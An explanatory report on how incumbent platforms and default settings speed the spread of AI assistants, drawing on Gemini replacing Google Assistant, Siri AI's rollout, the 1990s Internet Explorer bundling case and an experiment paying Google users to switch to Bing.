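# How Incumbent Platforms Affect the Speed at Which AI Capabilities Spread

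## What does it mean for AI to spread through platforms people already use?

An incumbent platform, such as Android, Windows, Chrome or WhatsApp, is a product with a large existing user base through which other products reach people. Since the first popular chatbots appeared, the companies behind such platforms have used them to bring artificial intelligence (AI) to people who had not sought it out. Economists call the spread of a technology through a population over time its diffusion. It is hard to determine how much incumbent platforms speed up the diffusion of AI, partly because "speed", "spread" and "user" each have several meanings.

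In September 2026, one phone owner might hear about ChatGPT, find it in the app store, install it and create an account. Another might have an Android phone and have said "Hey Google" to it for years, mostly to set timers. One morning, without his having changed anything, the same words open Gemini, Google's AI assistant (a general-purpose product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks).

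The second case, a real one, is Google's replacement of Google Assistant, the voice assistant it launched in 2016, with Gemini. In March 2025 Marquardt, a senior director at the company, announced in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* that the switch would happen on most phones later that year, but the date slipped. In August 2026 Google told remaining users by email that it would start removing Assistant on September 4 and that they could not switch back afterwards (Li, 2026, *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*). "Hey Google" and a long press of the power button would now open Gemini, according to Android Authority. By late September Google was removing Assistant on a wide scale (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*).

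Google moved some users from Assistant to Gemini against their wishes. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, cites users who found Assistant more reliable for smart-home controls and routines, and notes that it handled some commands offline that the Gemini app cannot. About eighteen months passed between the announcement and the removal, and Google said at the outset that phones too weak to run Gemini would keep Assistant.

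### The chain from developer to user

AI reaches people through a chain of five links: the model, the product, the platform, the distribution point and the user. The model developer trains the language model and decides who may build on it. The product maker turns it into something usable, choosing the interface, the price, many of the safeguards and sometimes the underlying model. The platform owner decides which devices qualify and what an assistant may read or do on them. A distribution point is where users come across a product, such as an app store, a default setting, a search page or a preinstalled app. Whoever runs it decides what appears there and in what order. Users can accept, ignore or replace what they find, within the limits set at the other four links.

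One company may hold every link but the last, or only some of them.

| Link | Gemini on an iPhone | Gemini on a Pixel 10 | Siri AI on an iPhone 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Google | Google | Apple, building on Google's Gemini models |
| Product | Google | Google | Apple |
| Platform | Apple | Google | Apple |
| Distribution point | App Store (Apple) | Preinstalled app and power button (Google) | iOS 27 update (Apple) |
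| What the user does | Finds and installs an app | Presses a button | Installs a system update |

The first two columns draw on Google's shopping guide, which says Gemini is ready to use on the Pixel 9 and 10 and directs owners of other phones to an app store. For the third, Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple that Apple would base its next models on Gemini while continuing to run its AI features on Apple's own devices and servers. The resulting assistant, Siri AI, arrived with the iOS 27 update on September 14, and only for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Google's advances can therefore reach iPhone owners through Apple's assistant, but Apple decides when to release them, and the phone must be new enough.

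The model inside a product may also be replaceable. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes code in iOS 27 that would let Anthropic's Claude appear inside Siri as an extension, as ChatGPT already does. The code is unreleased, so it is evidence only of what Apple has prepared for. Still, it is a reason not to treat a product's popularity as the popularity of one particular model.

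The clearest case of a platform affecting who gets an AI capability is in Europe. Apple announced in June, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), that iPhone and iPad users in the European Union would not get Siri AI when the new software came out, although Mac users there would. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which it reads as requiring it to give rival assistants the same deep access to the phone. By its account, it proposed to phase in that access over 18 months and the European Commission refused. Brussels disputes Apple's version, as ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports. Whoever is right, the dispute was about the phone rather than the assistant itself, which Apple could still offer on Macs.

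### Defaults, preinstallation, bundling and placement

A default is the option a user gets without choosing. The Siri app in iOS 27 starts with Siri, and the user can switch to ChatGPT at any time (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Preinstallation means supplying an app on a device before the buyer first switches it on, as Google does with Gemini on the Pixel 10. The man with the timers is a different case because Google changed the default on a phone he already owned. Bundling means supplying one product with another, at no separate price or at a joint price. Siri AI, for example, comes with the operating system and can't be bought by itself. Placement is how prominently a product is displayed. If one chatbot is at the top of an app store's search results and another is forty rows down, far fewer people will see the second.

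People often confuse preinstalling an app with making it the default, which weakens the evidence. A preinstalled app can go unused while the power button opens a competitor, so a study of preinstalled icons is little evidence of the value of being the app that button opens.

People stay with defaults for several reasons. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, treat staying as a matter of switching costs that differ from person to person, since many people lack the technical skill to change a setting or do not want the hassle. Some people stay through inattention, failing to reconsider a default even when another option would suit them better. Others stay because they like what they have. A choice screen removes the default by making the user pick a provider from a list, so it is useful as an experiment as well as a policy. The Digital Markets Act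 requires the largest platforms to show choice screens for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants.

AI assistants are experience goods, meaning that people learn their quality only by using them. Someone who has never tried one has little basis for deciding whether to seek one out. A default assistant might therefore lead some people to try AI who otherwise would not have, rather than only steering those who were already going to choose an assistant. This is the best theoretical reason to expect platforms to matter more for AI than they did for, say, the choice between two search engines, but it is not empirical evidence that they do.

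### Category, brand and version

"Platforms speed up adoption" can refer to changes in any of three measures. Category adoption is the share of people who use any product of a given kind. Brand share is each competing product's share of that use. Version diffusion is how fast a product's users move to a newer version.

Much of the best evidence on defaults concerns brand share in markets where nearly everyone already used a product of that kind. Chen and Schwartz assume in their model of search engines that virtually every consumer uses one engine or the other, so a firm that wins the default slot gains users only at its rival's expense. That assumption is sensible for search, but it fails for AI assistants wherever many people still don't use one. The large sums Google pays to be the default search engine are therefore good evidence that defaults move people between brands, but not that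 they bring new people into a category.

The browser case against Microsoft in the late 1990s has a similar limit. Chen and Schwartz recall that Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that agreed to make it the default, but only to 30% at the others. That gap is large even if the two groups of providers differed in other ways. But these figures are shares of people who were already browsing the web, so someone who switched from Netscape to Explorer raised Explorer's share without adding to the number of people online.

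New versions of a product can spread very fast because the hard part, getting the product to people, is already done. By Apple's count of devices that used the App Store on a given day, iOS 26 was on 66% of iPhones 150 days after its release, as 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) reports, and on 79% by June 7, nearly nine months after release, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Its successor may be spreading faster. Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, reports that iOS 27 was on 60.7% of iPhones by December 5, after 82 days. That figure comes from a Czech technology site's own tracker, so it is only loosely comparable with Apple's.

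The 60.7% update figure is an upper limit on the share of iPhone owners who have Siri AI, and the true share is lower by an unknown amount. An older phone can run iOS 27 without Siri AI, and Apple had announced that iPhones in the EU would do the same. Language also limits access, since Apple did not extend Siri AI to more languages until October 26. A company can update a product that runs on its own servers without users changing anything on their phones. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, for example, users can have the new one the same day.

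Whether a change counts as adoption can depend on how the product is categorized. When "Hey Google" began to open Gemini, a man who had used it for years to set timers could be counted as an existing user of voice assistants who got a new version, or as a new user of assistants built on language models. Both counts are defensible, but a forecaster who mixes them will count some people as new to AI when they have only had a software update.

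### From availability to reliance

"Spread" can also refer to any of four stages in a person's adoption of a product. The first is availability, when the person could use the product if they wanted to. The second is first trial. The third is sustained use, which continues after the first trial and is measured over a stated period. The fourth is reliance, when people have arranged their work or habits around the product and would lose something if it disappeared. Usage logs are a poor guide to reliance because they record how often people open an app, not what they would do without it.

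Suppose a phone maker adds an assistant called Finch to a system update that reaches 1 billion phones, each with a different owner. In the first month, 200 million people open Finch at least once, some of them by accident. Of those 200 million, 20 million use it every week for the next twelve weeks. The company could truthfully report any of these figures as its number of users, even though the largest is fifty times the smallest. The first measures availability, the second measures first trial, and the third measures sustained use.

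Suppose Finch has a rival, Wren, with no platform to distribute it. People have installed Wren on 60 million phones, and 30 million people use it every week. Finch is on nearly seventeen times as many phones but has only 20 million regular users. If 15 million of them used to be regular users of Wren, the update that put Finch on a billion phones brought at most 5 million people into regular use of AI assistants. Real announcements rarely include enough detail to calculate this number. Monthly active users, a common measure, typically counts anyone who opened the product at least once in a month, so it falls somewhere between trial and sustained use.

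### The S-shaped curve

The share of a population that uses a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. One common explanation is that people learn about the technology from those who already use it. Growth is slow early on because there are few users to learn from, and slow later because few people are left to learn. Another is that people differ in how much the technology is worth to them. As it gets cheaper or better, it becomes worth adopting for a few enthusiasts, then for the large middle group, then for the holdouts. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) lists classic studies that include work by the economist Zvi Griliches in 1957, Everett Rogers in 1962, and Frank Bass in 1969.

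A platform could change the adoption curve by supplying many users at the start, skipping much of the slow beginning. It could also steepen the middle, or raise the ceiling by reaching people who would never install an app on their own. Or it could make availability jump almost overnight without changing sustained use in any of these ways. Adoption of iOS 26 rose 66 percentage points in the first 150 days and 13 more in the following 115, which resembles the upper half of an S-curve. Products spread this way when their owners push them to existing customers, and there is little reason to expect people's habits to follow the same curve.

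Use can also fall before it rises. Alpay and Alpay describe total use as the sum of curiosity, which fades, and useful habit, which grows, so use can dip after launch if curiosity fades faster than habits form. Their data are partly synthetic, so the idea is more useful than their estimates. But it fits platform launches well, since an update makes many people curious in the same week, and the first month's numbers may therefore be the least informative.

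The way platforms spread AI affects how fast new capabilities reach people and where governments can regulate them. If platforms turn non-users into regular users, a capability that ships in a phone update could be part of daily life for hundreds of millions of people within a year, and schools, employers and regulators would have about that long to prepare. If platforms mostly move people between brands, the pace depends far more on whether people find AI worth using. Governments can impose duties on the developer before a model comes out, or on the company that controls the phone, the app store or the default. As the European iPhones show, a rule aimed at the platform can affect who gets an AI product even when nobody has objected to the model inside it.

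## Did shipping browsers with new computers speed their adoption?

In the late 1990s Microsoft used Windows, which ran on nearly all personal computers (PCs), to distribute its web browser, Internet Explorer, at the expense of the leading browser, Netscape Navigator. Work by a federal court and several economists provides good evidence that shipping a browser with new PCs increased its market share and got new versions into use sooner, but much weaker evidence that it brought more people onto the web.

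### How Microsoft closed Netscape's best channels

Netscape Navigator first spread without help from a platform. Netscape released it in December 1994, and within four months three-quarters of internet users had adopted it, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). But internet users were then an unusual group, and far fewer than the about 100 million people who used Windows. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) puts their number at 4 to 6 million, possibly most of them scientists, engineers and other technical users.

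In May 1995 Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, wrote in a memo that Netscape's browser, Navigator, was "dominant, with 70% usage share". He worried that developers would write programs for the browser instead of for Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice later quoted the memo in its case against Microsoft. In August 1995 Microsoft released Internet Explorer, a hasty adaptation of Mosaic, an older browser from the University of Illinois. It was much worse than Navigator.

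Most new internet users got their browser preinstalled on a PC or with a subscription from an internet provider. Netscape could also offer downloads or mail out disks, but the court held that no other channel was nearly as efficient, according to findings of fact posted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006). Microsoft tried to keep Navigator out of both main channels. It required PC makers to ship Explorer with every new Windows computer, told them informally not to ship Navigator, and threatened those that did. PC makers kept looking for ways to offer a choice because their customers wanted Navigator, but Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson report that it largely disappeared from new machines. In early 1996 Microsoft also gave AOL, the largest internet provider, a favorable place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL promoted Explorer almost exclusively. The court attributed an "enormous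 surge" in Explorer's share to this deal, according to findings reposted by HackerNoon. By estimates that the court cited, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, tried to monopolize browsers, and tied its browser to Windows. He did not find that its contracts with other companies amounted to unlawful exclusive dealing (Scoop, *Conclusions of Law*, 2000). In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the core of the ruling on the Windows monopoly, reversed the ruling on monopolizing browsers, and sent the tying claim back for reconsideration. The government then dropped that claim. These rulings don't establish how much the distribution mattered, because a tactic can be illegal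 even if it has little effect.

### Which browser, and which version of it

Bresnahan and Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, took up an old question about diffusion: how much of it is due to technical progress, and how much to economic forces such as distribution? Using a new source of data on browser use, they ran two analyses, one of how fast people moved to new versions and one of how use was divided between the brands. In both, distribution with new PCs had a larger effect than technical improvement did. (Bresnahan had been chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division during part of the Microsoft case, which some readers may want to know.)

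The effect of shipping a browser with new computers is hard to separate from the effect of improving the browser, because the two tend to happen together. Internet Explorer 3, for example, was better than version 2 and also started to come with new computers. It helps that some people got a browser with their computer while others had to download the same one. Whether new Windows PCs came with the latest Navigator changed over time, as did the arrangements for supplying Explorer with Apple's Macs.

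Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, describe a variation on the 2005 regressions that shows how the separation works. Let s be the share of a brand's users who have its newest version. The regression explains the log-odds of that share:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = version effect + effect of time since release + effect of distribution

The version effect measures technical improvement. It would be large if people quickly adopted a new release even where they had to get it themselves. If they mostly had the release where it came with the computer, the distribution term would account for the difference.

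The 2011 paper, a draft marked as incomplete, also estimates the size of the effect. It uses surveys of web users that the Georgia Institute of Technology ran twice a year from October 1995 to October 1998. Among 5,556 respondents who used Internet Explorer on Windows, only 40% had the newest version. Going from no chance to certainty that a person's computer had come with that version raised the probability of using it by 71 percentage points, or by 113 points when the estimate allowed the effect to differ between kinds of people. Since a probability can't rise by more than 100 points, the sensible reading is that each one-point increase in the chance that a computer came with the newest version raised the probability of using it by about one point.

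Much of this result is nearly automatic. Everyone in the sample used Explorer, so someone who had just bought a PC with Explorer 4 on it was running Explorer 4 unless they went out of their way to run something older. It is more informative that so few of the others had upgraded, even though the newest version was free and had been out for nearly seven months on average.

Brand choice is a harder test of distribution's influence, because a buyer who found Explorer on a new PC could still download Navigator. Bresnahan and Yin's finding that distribution mattered more than browser improvements is therefore more informative here. But it applies only to the range of distribution and improvements they studied, and does not show that distribution would have outweighed any improvement, however large.

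Both analyses examine which browser, or which version, people had if they already used one, so neither estimates how many people adopted browsers in the first place. Bresnahan and Yin do conclude that distribution mattered for the direction of technical change in the whole economy, since so much commercial software depended on browsers, but that claim is about what developers built, not how many people went online.

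The Microsoft episode could not easily have supplied such a count either. PC makers wanted to ship Navigator, so if Microsoft had left them alone, most new computers would presumably have come with a browser anyway. The contest therefore lets us compare one preinstalled browser with another. To learn whether preinstallation brought people onto the web, we would need to compare PCs with and without a browser. A beginner with no browser would probably have had more trouble getting online, but we don't know how many would have given up.

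### Why the boom in PC sales mattered

Netscape's early lead seemed large enough to make its browser the standard, and *Standard Setting in Markets* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2004) describes Microsoft's later victory as a puzzle. Part of the explanation is that people were buying computers at a record pace, often to get on the internet for the first time. Microsoft could overtake Netscape by supplying its browser to these newcomers until they outnumbered existing users, without having to convert Netscape's users.

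Suppose that 10 million people are online and all of them use Navigator. Over the next two years, another 30 million people buy a PC to get online. The PCs come with only Explorer, and two-thirds of the buyers keep using it. Explorer now has 20 million of 40 million users, or half the market, even though none of the original users switched. If Microsoft had the same control over PC makers and two-thirds of buyers still kept Explorer, but only 3 million people had bought PCs, Explorer would have 2 million of 13 million users, or about 15%.

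Preinstallation could also reach existing users whenever they replaced their computers, since Navigator did not move to the new machine by itself. But people replace their computers gradually, and someone who has already chosen a browser knows which one to look for. So preinstallation is likely to shift brand share most while a product category is growing fast, and much less once most people have a favorite.

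The example also depends on each person settling on one browser. Chan and colleagues think people did this with browsers but often use several AI products for different tasks. If they are right, an AI assistant that comes with a phone could gain millions of users without its rivals losing any.

### Why people kept what they were given

Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin consider three reasons why people might have stayed with an old browser when a better one was free. Downloading may have been a nuisance, especially over a slow modem. People may have known about the alternative but thought it hardly better. Or they may not have known what was available, because finding out takes time.

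They built a model to tell these apart. Each month, a user may learn about the newest version of their browser. A user who does then decides whether the improvement is worth the trouble of downloading, given that another version will be out soon. The monthly probability of upgrading is the chance of learning about the new version multiplied by the chance of downloading it once informed.

The survey asked people whether they had the most up-to-date version of their browser, and the server logged which version they were using, so their answers could be checked. Among the Explorer users, 44% got the answer wrong or did not know. These people had volunteered for an online survey about the web, and more than a quarter of them worked with computers, so the general public was probably worse informed.

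An informed user would download the new version an estimated 96% of the time, but the overall chance of upgrading in a given month was only 13%, so the monthly chance of learning about the new version must have been about 13.5%. Taken at face value, these averages imply that eliminating the time and effort of downloading would have raised the monthly upgrade rate by about half a percentage point, whereas telling everyone about the new version would have led nearly all of them to install it. Faster modems made people more likely to upgrade, but the effect was small by comparison. Younger people, men, and those who spent more time online learned of new versions sooner.

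This explanation of defaults is appealing, and it goes beyond the 2005 result. People don't have to find out that a preinstalled browser exists, and having one may give them less reason to find out about anything else. Windows 98 tied Internet Explorer closely to the operating system, and Windows 98 users were less likely than others to know whether their browser was current.

There are reasons to doubt the 96% figure, however. The paper assumed equal steps in quality between versions, rather than estimating them, and also assumed the rate at which users discount the future. And "finding out" seems to include obstacles that have little to do with ignorance. In the model, people whose employer paid for their connection were much less likely to learn of new versions. These people were less likely to know what they had, but the paper also notes that IT departments held back upgrades to keep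 everyone on the same software. An office worker who knew about Explorer 4 but wasn't allowed to install it could look, in this model, like one who had never heard of it. Indifference to new versions could also be counted as ignorance.

The simple averages also predict too much upgrading. At 13% a month, about 61% of users should have had the newest version after 6.8 months, but only 40% did. Some of the gap is due to people who hardly ever check for new software, who pull the average down. Even so, the model is better treated as evidence that information matters than as a precise measure of how much.

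According to the paper, information costs are unlikely to matter equally everywhere. Keen music listeners, for example, would soon hear about a new version of Apple's iTunes, so supplying it with computers might make little difference. By that reasoning, being the default should help an obscure product more than a famous one.

### Better, free and growing anyway

Internet Explorer improved a great deal during these years, it was free, and the web was growing regardless of what Microsoft did. Could these facts explain Explorer's success without bundling?

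Quality was clearly necessary. The latest Explorer came with new Windows computers from the first version onward, yet people had little reason to use the early versions, and Navigator went on dominating. By version 3, in August 1996, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson judge that only a modest gap remained, and version 4 nearly closed it a year later. Jackson (1999), in *How Did Microsoft Get Ahead of the Competition*, found that by late 1996 the average user could not see a significant difference between the two. Bundling a poor browser had achieved very little. (Microsoft was also tightening its grip on PC makers and internet providers in 1996, so we can't credit the whole change to better software.)

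But quality does not fully explain Explorer's growth. Jackson found that Explorer never became enough better than Navigator to make many Navigator users switch. If quality had been the main force, we would expect Explorer's share to have leveled off once the browsers were roughly equal, since users would have had little reason to change. Instead it kept climbing, as it would if new PC buyers were using whichever browser came with their computer.

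Price is a weaker alternative to bundling as an explanation for adoption than it seems, at least for households. Netscape's license allowed free use only for evaluation and education, but in practice households could download the browser without paying. Microsoft's free browser hurt Netscape more by taking away the business revenue that its development depended on.

As noted above, Explorer gained far more ground at internet providers that made it the default than at the rest, although subscribers to both could get the same browser at the same price. Some of that gap may be due to differences between subscribers, since AOL's customers were perhaps less technical than most and more inclined to keep the default browser.

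In findings posted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), Jackson wrote that the reversal might not have happened without the improvements to Explorer, and that some of it was "undoubtedly" due to Microsoft including the browser with Windows at no extra charge. He added that the shares would have moved far less if Microsoft had not used its monopoly power and profits. This seems about right, though it is a judge's verdict, and he did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

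The web's growth undermines claims that bundling sped the adoption of browsers in general. The number of people online rose steeply while Microsoft was bundling Explorer, but it had been rising before, and many people bought computers because they wanted the web. Bundling can still explain Explorer's share of the browser market, since the web's growth was what made distribution through new PCs so valuable. The economist Benjamin Klein argues in *The Microsoft Case* that consumers benefited significantly from Microsoft giving its browser away, integrating it into Windows and paying for distribution. Even if he is right, that benefit doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have stayed offline.

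### Europe's choice screen and the rise of Chrome

A decade later, European regulators tried to weaken Explorer's advantage as the default browser. In a December 2009 settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft agreed to show a choice screen for five years to Windows users in Europe whose default browser was Internet Explorer. The screen launched in March 2010, and by that November the Commission had counted 84 million browser downloads through it. The count alone is weak evidence of the screen's effect, since some of these people would have downloaded another browser anyway and others may have gone straight back to Explorer.

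Microsoft left the browser choice screen out of an update to Windows 7, and about 15 million people did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft called this a technical error. The European Commission fined the company €561 million in March 2013, and the obligation to show the screen expired at the end of 2014.

Those fourteen months were a messy, accidental experiment. Mozilla, the maker of the rival browser Firefox, said that its downloads fell while the screen was missing and recovered when it came back. The timing suggests that the screen affected what people downloaded. But Mozilla put its loss at 6 to 9 million downloads, which would mean that 40% to 60% of the people affected would have chosen Firefox. That looks too high, and Mozilla had an interest in the answer. Also, if rival browsers' share across Europe had depended on the screen, somebody would probably have noticed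 its absence sooner.

Explorer was losing ground even in countries that never had a choice screen. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Explorer around 2012, according to Chan and colleagues. By 2015 Chrome had roughly half of the desktop market (Tamary and Feitelson, *The Rise of Chrome*, 2015). Microsoft has never stopped supplying its own browser with Windows, yet hundreds of millions of people installed Chrome, which still leads on PCs today.

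Tamary and Feitelson compared Chrome with Explorer and Firefox and surveyed users about the importance of 25 features. They found that Google had chosen which features to work on somewhat better than its competitors had, and they consider Chrome's rise consistent with technical superiority. An earlier study, *Mining Usage Data and Development Artifacts* (2012), used web server logs to track Chrome's adoption and found it consistent across operating systems. That pattern fits with people seeking Chrome out, since different systems came with different browsers.

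However, Chrome did not win on quality alone. Google advertised it on its own search page, one of the most visited pages in the world, and paid for some preinstallation, beginning with Sony's laptops in 2009. Tamary and Feitelson think technical reasons and marketing probably both contributed to the shift from Explorer. So Chrome is a poor example of a product succeeding without an incumbent platform. It does show that control of the operating system was not enough to protect Microsoft's browser from a better one whose owner could advertise it widely.

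This is what we would expect if lack of information was the main obstacle. People learned from a notice on the search page that another browser existed, and they could install it in a couple of clicks. Even so, Chrome took about four years to pass Explorer, which by then had led the market for more than a decade, so being the default may have kept Explorer in the lead much longer. Chrome also changed how new versions spread by updating itself in the background, so its users no longer had to find out that a new version existed.

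## How much does being the default search engine change what people use?

Google pays other companies more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default in their browsers and on their phones. Most of the money is a share of the advertising revenue from the resulting searches, and the largest part goes to Apple, whose Safari browser comes with every iPhone. The payments seem puzzling at first because Google already handles about 90% of the world's searches, most of its users rate it well above its nearest rival, and anyone can change the setting.

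Much of what outsiders know about Google's payments for default placement comes from a lawsuit. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its default contracts. He later limited the contracts to one year at a time instead of banning the payments, and Google is contesting the ruling. His 2024 opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia), puts the payments at $26.3 billion for 2021, and estimates that Apple alone received $20 billion for 2022. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Another fifth went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

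Google's internal modeling projected that if Apple chose another default, Google would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. Apple never switched, so nobody knows whether the projection was right. But Google made it for its own planning, not for the court, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

Google's payments are a poor measure of how many people use Google because it is the default. Google pays for every search made through the default, including searches by people who would have used Google anyway. A popular search engine would therefore pay a lot even if the default changed hardly anyone's behavior.

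### Why pay for users who prefer you anyway?

Suppose a browser has 90 million users, of whom 75 million prefer one search engine and 15 million prefer its rival. A third of each group never change the default. If the popular engine is the default, it gets all 75 million users who prefer it and 5 million who prefer the rival, for a total of 80 million. If the rival is the default, the popular engine gets only the 50 million who switch to it. Being the default therefore adds 30 million users to the popular engine, even though five out of six people already prefer it.

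The default position would also bring the rival 30 million users, taking it from 10 million to 40 million. So popularity alone does not explain who wins the bidding. In *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, Chen and Schwartz argue that the outcome depends on how much money each firm can make from the position. If the popular engine earns $40 a year from each user and its rival earns $25, the popular engine can bid up to $1.2 billion a year and the rival up to $750 million.

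In their model, the better search engine usually wins the default position, but not always. The winner then has an incentive to show more ads or collect more data, because users who find switching a nuisance will put up with it. Under mild assumptions, the default engine ends up giving users a worse deal than its rival, if you ignore the trouble of switching. Google's willingness to pay for the default position is therefore weak evidence about whether its users are better off.

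The model assumes that people know how good both engines are. If they don't, a default also affects what they learn, because people who never leave Google never find out whether they would like another engine. Market data can hardly show this effect, because the people who have tried a rival are mostly those who were already curious about it.

### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, avoided this problem by paying people to switch. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website. They had 2,354 participants install a browser extension that recorded their searches in Chrome or Edge, Microsoft's browser. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them were Google users.

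The researchers divided the Google users at random into a control group and three others:

- They asked the Active Choice group which search engine they wanted as their default, and guided them through the settings.
- They offered the Default Change group $10 to make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, their default for two days. After that they gave no further instructions.
- They offered the Switch Bonus group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for at least 90% of their searches over two weeks. Then they asked them to choose a default, with the same guidance as the Active Choice group.

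Active Choice removes the effort of switching and makes people think about it, but gives them no experience of Bing. Switch Bonus adds two weeks of using Bing. Default Change gives people a shorter compulsory trial, after which they have to remember to switch back if they want to.

In the Active Choice group, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, or about two of 149. If many people had been using Google only because they had never got around to changing it, many more should have switched when the researchers guided them through the settings. Bing users were more likely to switch, with 14% choosing Google, but there were only 32 of them in the group.

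In the Switch Bonus group, by contrast, a $1 offer gave Bing 31% of the group's searches during the two weeks. A $10 offer raised that to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people evidently cared very little which engine they used, while a minority cared a lot.

After the two weeks, 33% of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. People who accept money to use Bing probably dislike it less than most, so it is fairer to compare whole groups. In the last week of the study, Bing had 22% of searches in the Switch Bonus group, including people who had turned down the offer, and 2.5% in the Active Choice group. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random and asked both groups to choose a search engine, so the main difference was that many in the Switch Bonus group had spent two weeks using Bing.

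Before the trial, Google users in the $10 group rated Google well ahead of Bing on overall quality. Afterwards, the gap was more than a third smaller. In an exit survey that allowed multiple answers, 66% of people who had kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The experiment can't fully separate getting used to a product from discovering that it is good, but both require using it.

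This goes beyond the evidence on browsers in the 1990s, when many people didn't know a newer version existed. Google users have presumably heard of Bing, but they misjudged how much they would like it, and asking them to choose did nothing to correct that.

In the Default Change group, 81% accepted the $10. They could go back to Google from the third day, and Bing's share of their searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Among those who were still using Bing at the end and answered the exit survey, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

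People paid to switch to Bing for two days ended up using it more than people paid to switch for two weeks (the Switch Bonus group). Bing's share settled at about 40% across the whole two-day group, compared with 22% for the Switch Bonus group. Part of the gap is due to more people accepting the shorter offer. But the researchers had also reminded the Switch Bonus group that they could go back to Google and shown them how. Without a reminder, many people who preferred Google stayed with Bing.

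### A model of who stays and who leaves

Allcott and his coauthors use these comparisons to estimate a model of demand. People start with their browser's default engine, Google in Chrome and Bing in Edge. Some never reconsider it. The rest eventually do, and they switch if the other engine seems better by more than the cost of changing. In simplified notation, the share of a browser's users who end up with the other engine is:

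share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider, q is how much better the other engine seems (negative if it seems worse), and c is how much of a nuisance switching is. S converts q − c into the fraction of attentive people who would switch, which is not all or none because people's tastes differ. The formula gives four possible reasons for Google's high share in Chrome: Bing may be worse, people may think it is worse than it is, switching may be a nuisance, or people may not be paying attention.

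The researchers estimate the cost of switching at less than half a cent per two weeks, based mainly on the difference between the Active Choice and control groups. They estimate φ at 34%, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%, based mainly on the extra Bing use in the Default Change group. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, compared with $2.99 after trying it.

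Even a change of 21 cents has a large effect on people's choices because so many are nearly indifferent. In the model, about 3% of Chrome users would pick Bing if they had to choose today, and about 18% would if they had all tried it first.

On these figures, if Chrome came with Bing as its default, the 34% of users who never reconsider would keep it. Of the other 66%, 18% would try Bing and decide to stay, which adds 12% of all Chrome users. Bing's share of searches in Chrome would rise from just over 1% today to about 46%, even though only 18% of people would choose it with full information.

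In this simulation, Google would lose about 45% of its searches in Chrome, less than the 60% to 80% it expected to lose on iPhones. The difference may be because defaults are harder to change on phones, or because Google expected Apple to promote the replacement.

The word "never" is the weakest part of the model, because the study followed people for only two months. Someone who hasn't gone back to Google after eight weeks might do so after eight months, perhaps when they buy a new computer. If so, 34% is too high as a long-run estimate, and the effect of changing the default would gradually shrink.

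### What different policies would do

The researchers also adjusted the mix of Chrome and Edge users to match the US desktop market, then simulated several policies. The last column of the table shows the estimated benefit or harm to consumers in dollars per person per year.

| Simulated policy | Google's share of searches | Change in consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | n/a |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
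| Active choice in both Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen in Chrome after two weeks | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

If everyone had to choose a search engine, Google's share would rise slightly, because more Edge users would switch to Google than Chrome users would switch to Bing. Nearly all of the gain to consumers would come from Edge users getting the engine they prefer. Microsoft's default keeps people on Bing just as Google's keeps people on Google, but a larger fraction of Edge users would prefer a different engine.

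Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but it would leave many people with an engine they dislike, a loss of roughly $73 per person. Nobody in the experiment was offered more than $25, so the researchers had to assume how much the most loyal Google users value it, and they capped that value at $25 per two weeks. With a cap of $50, the loss would be about $110. The market share estimates depend less on the cap.

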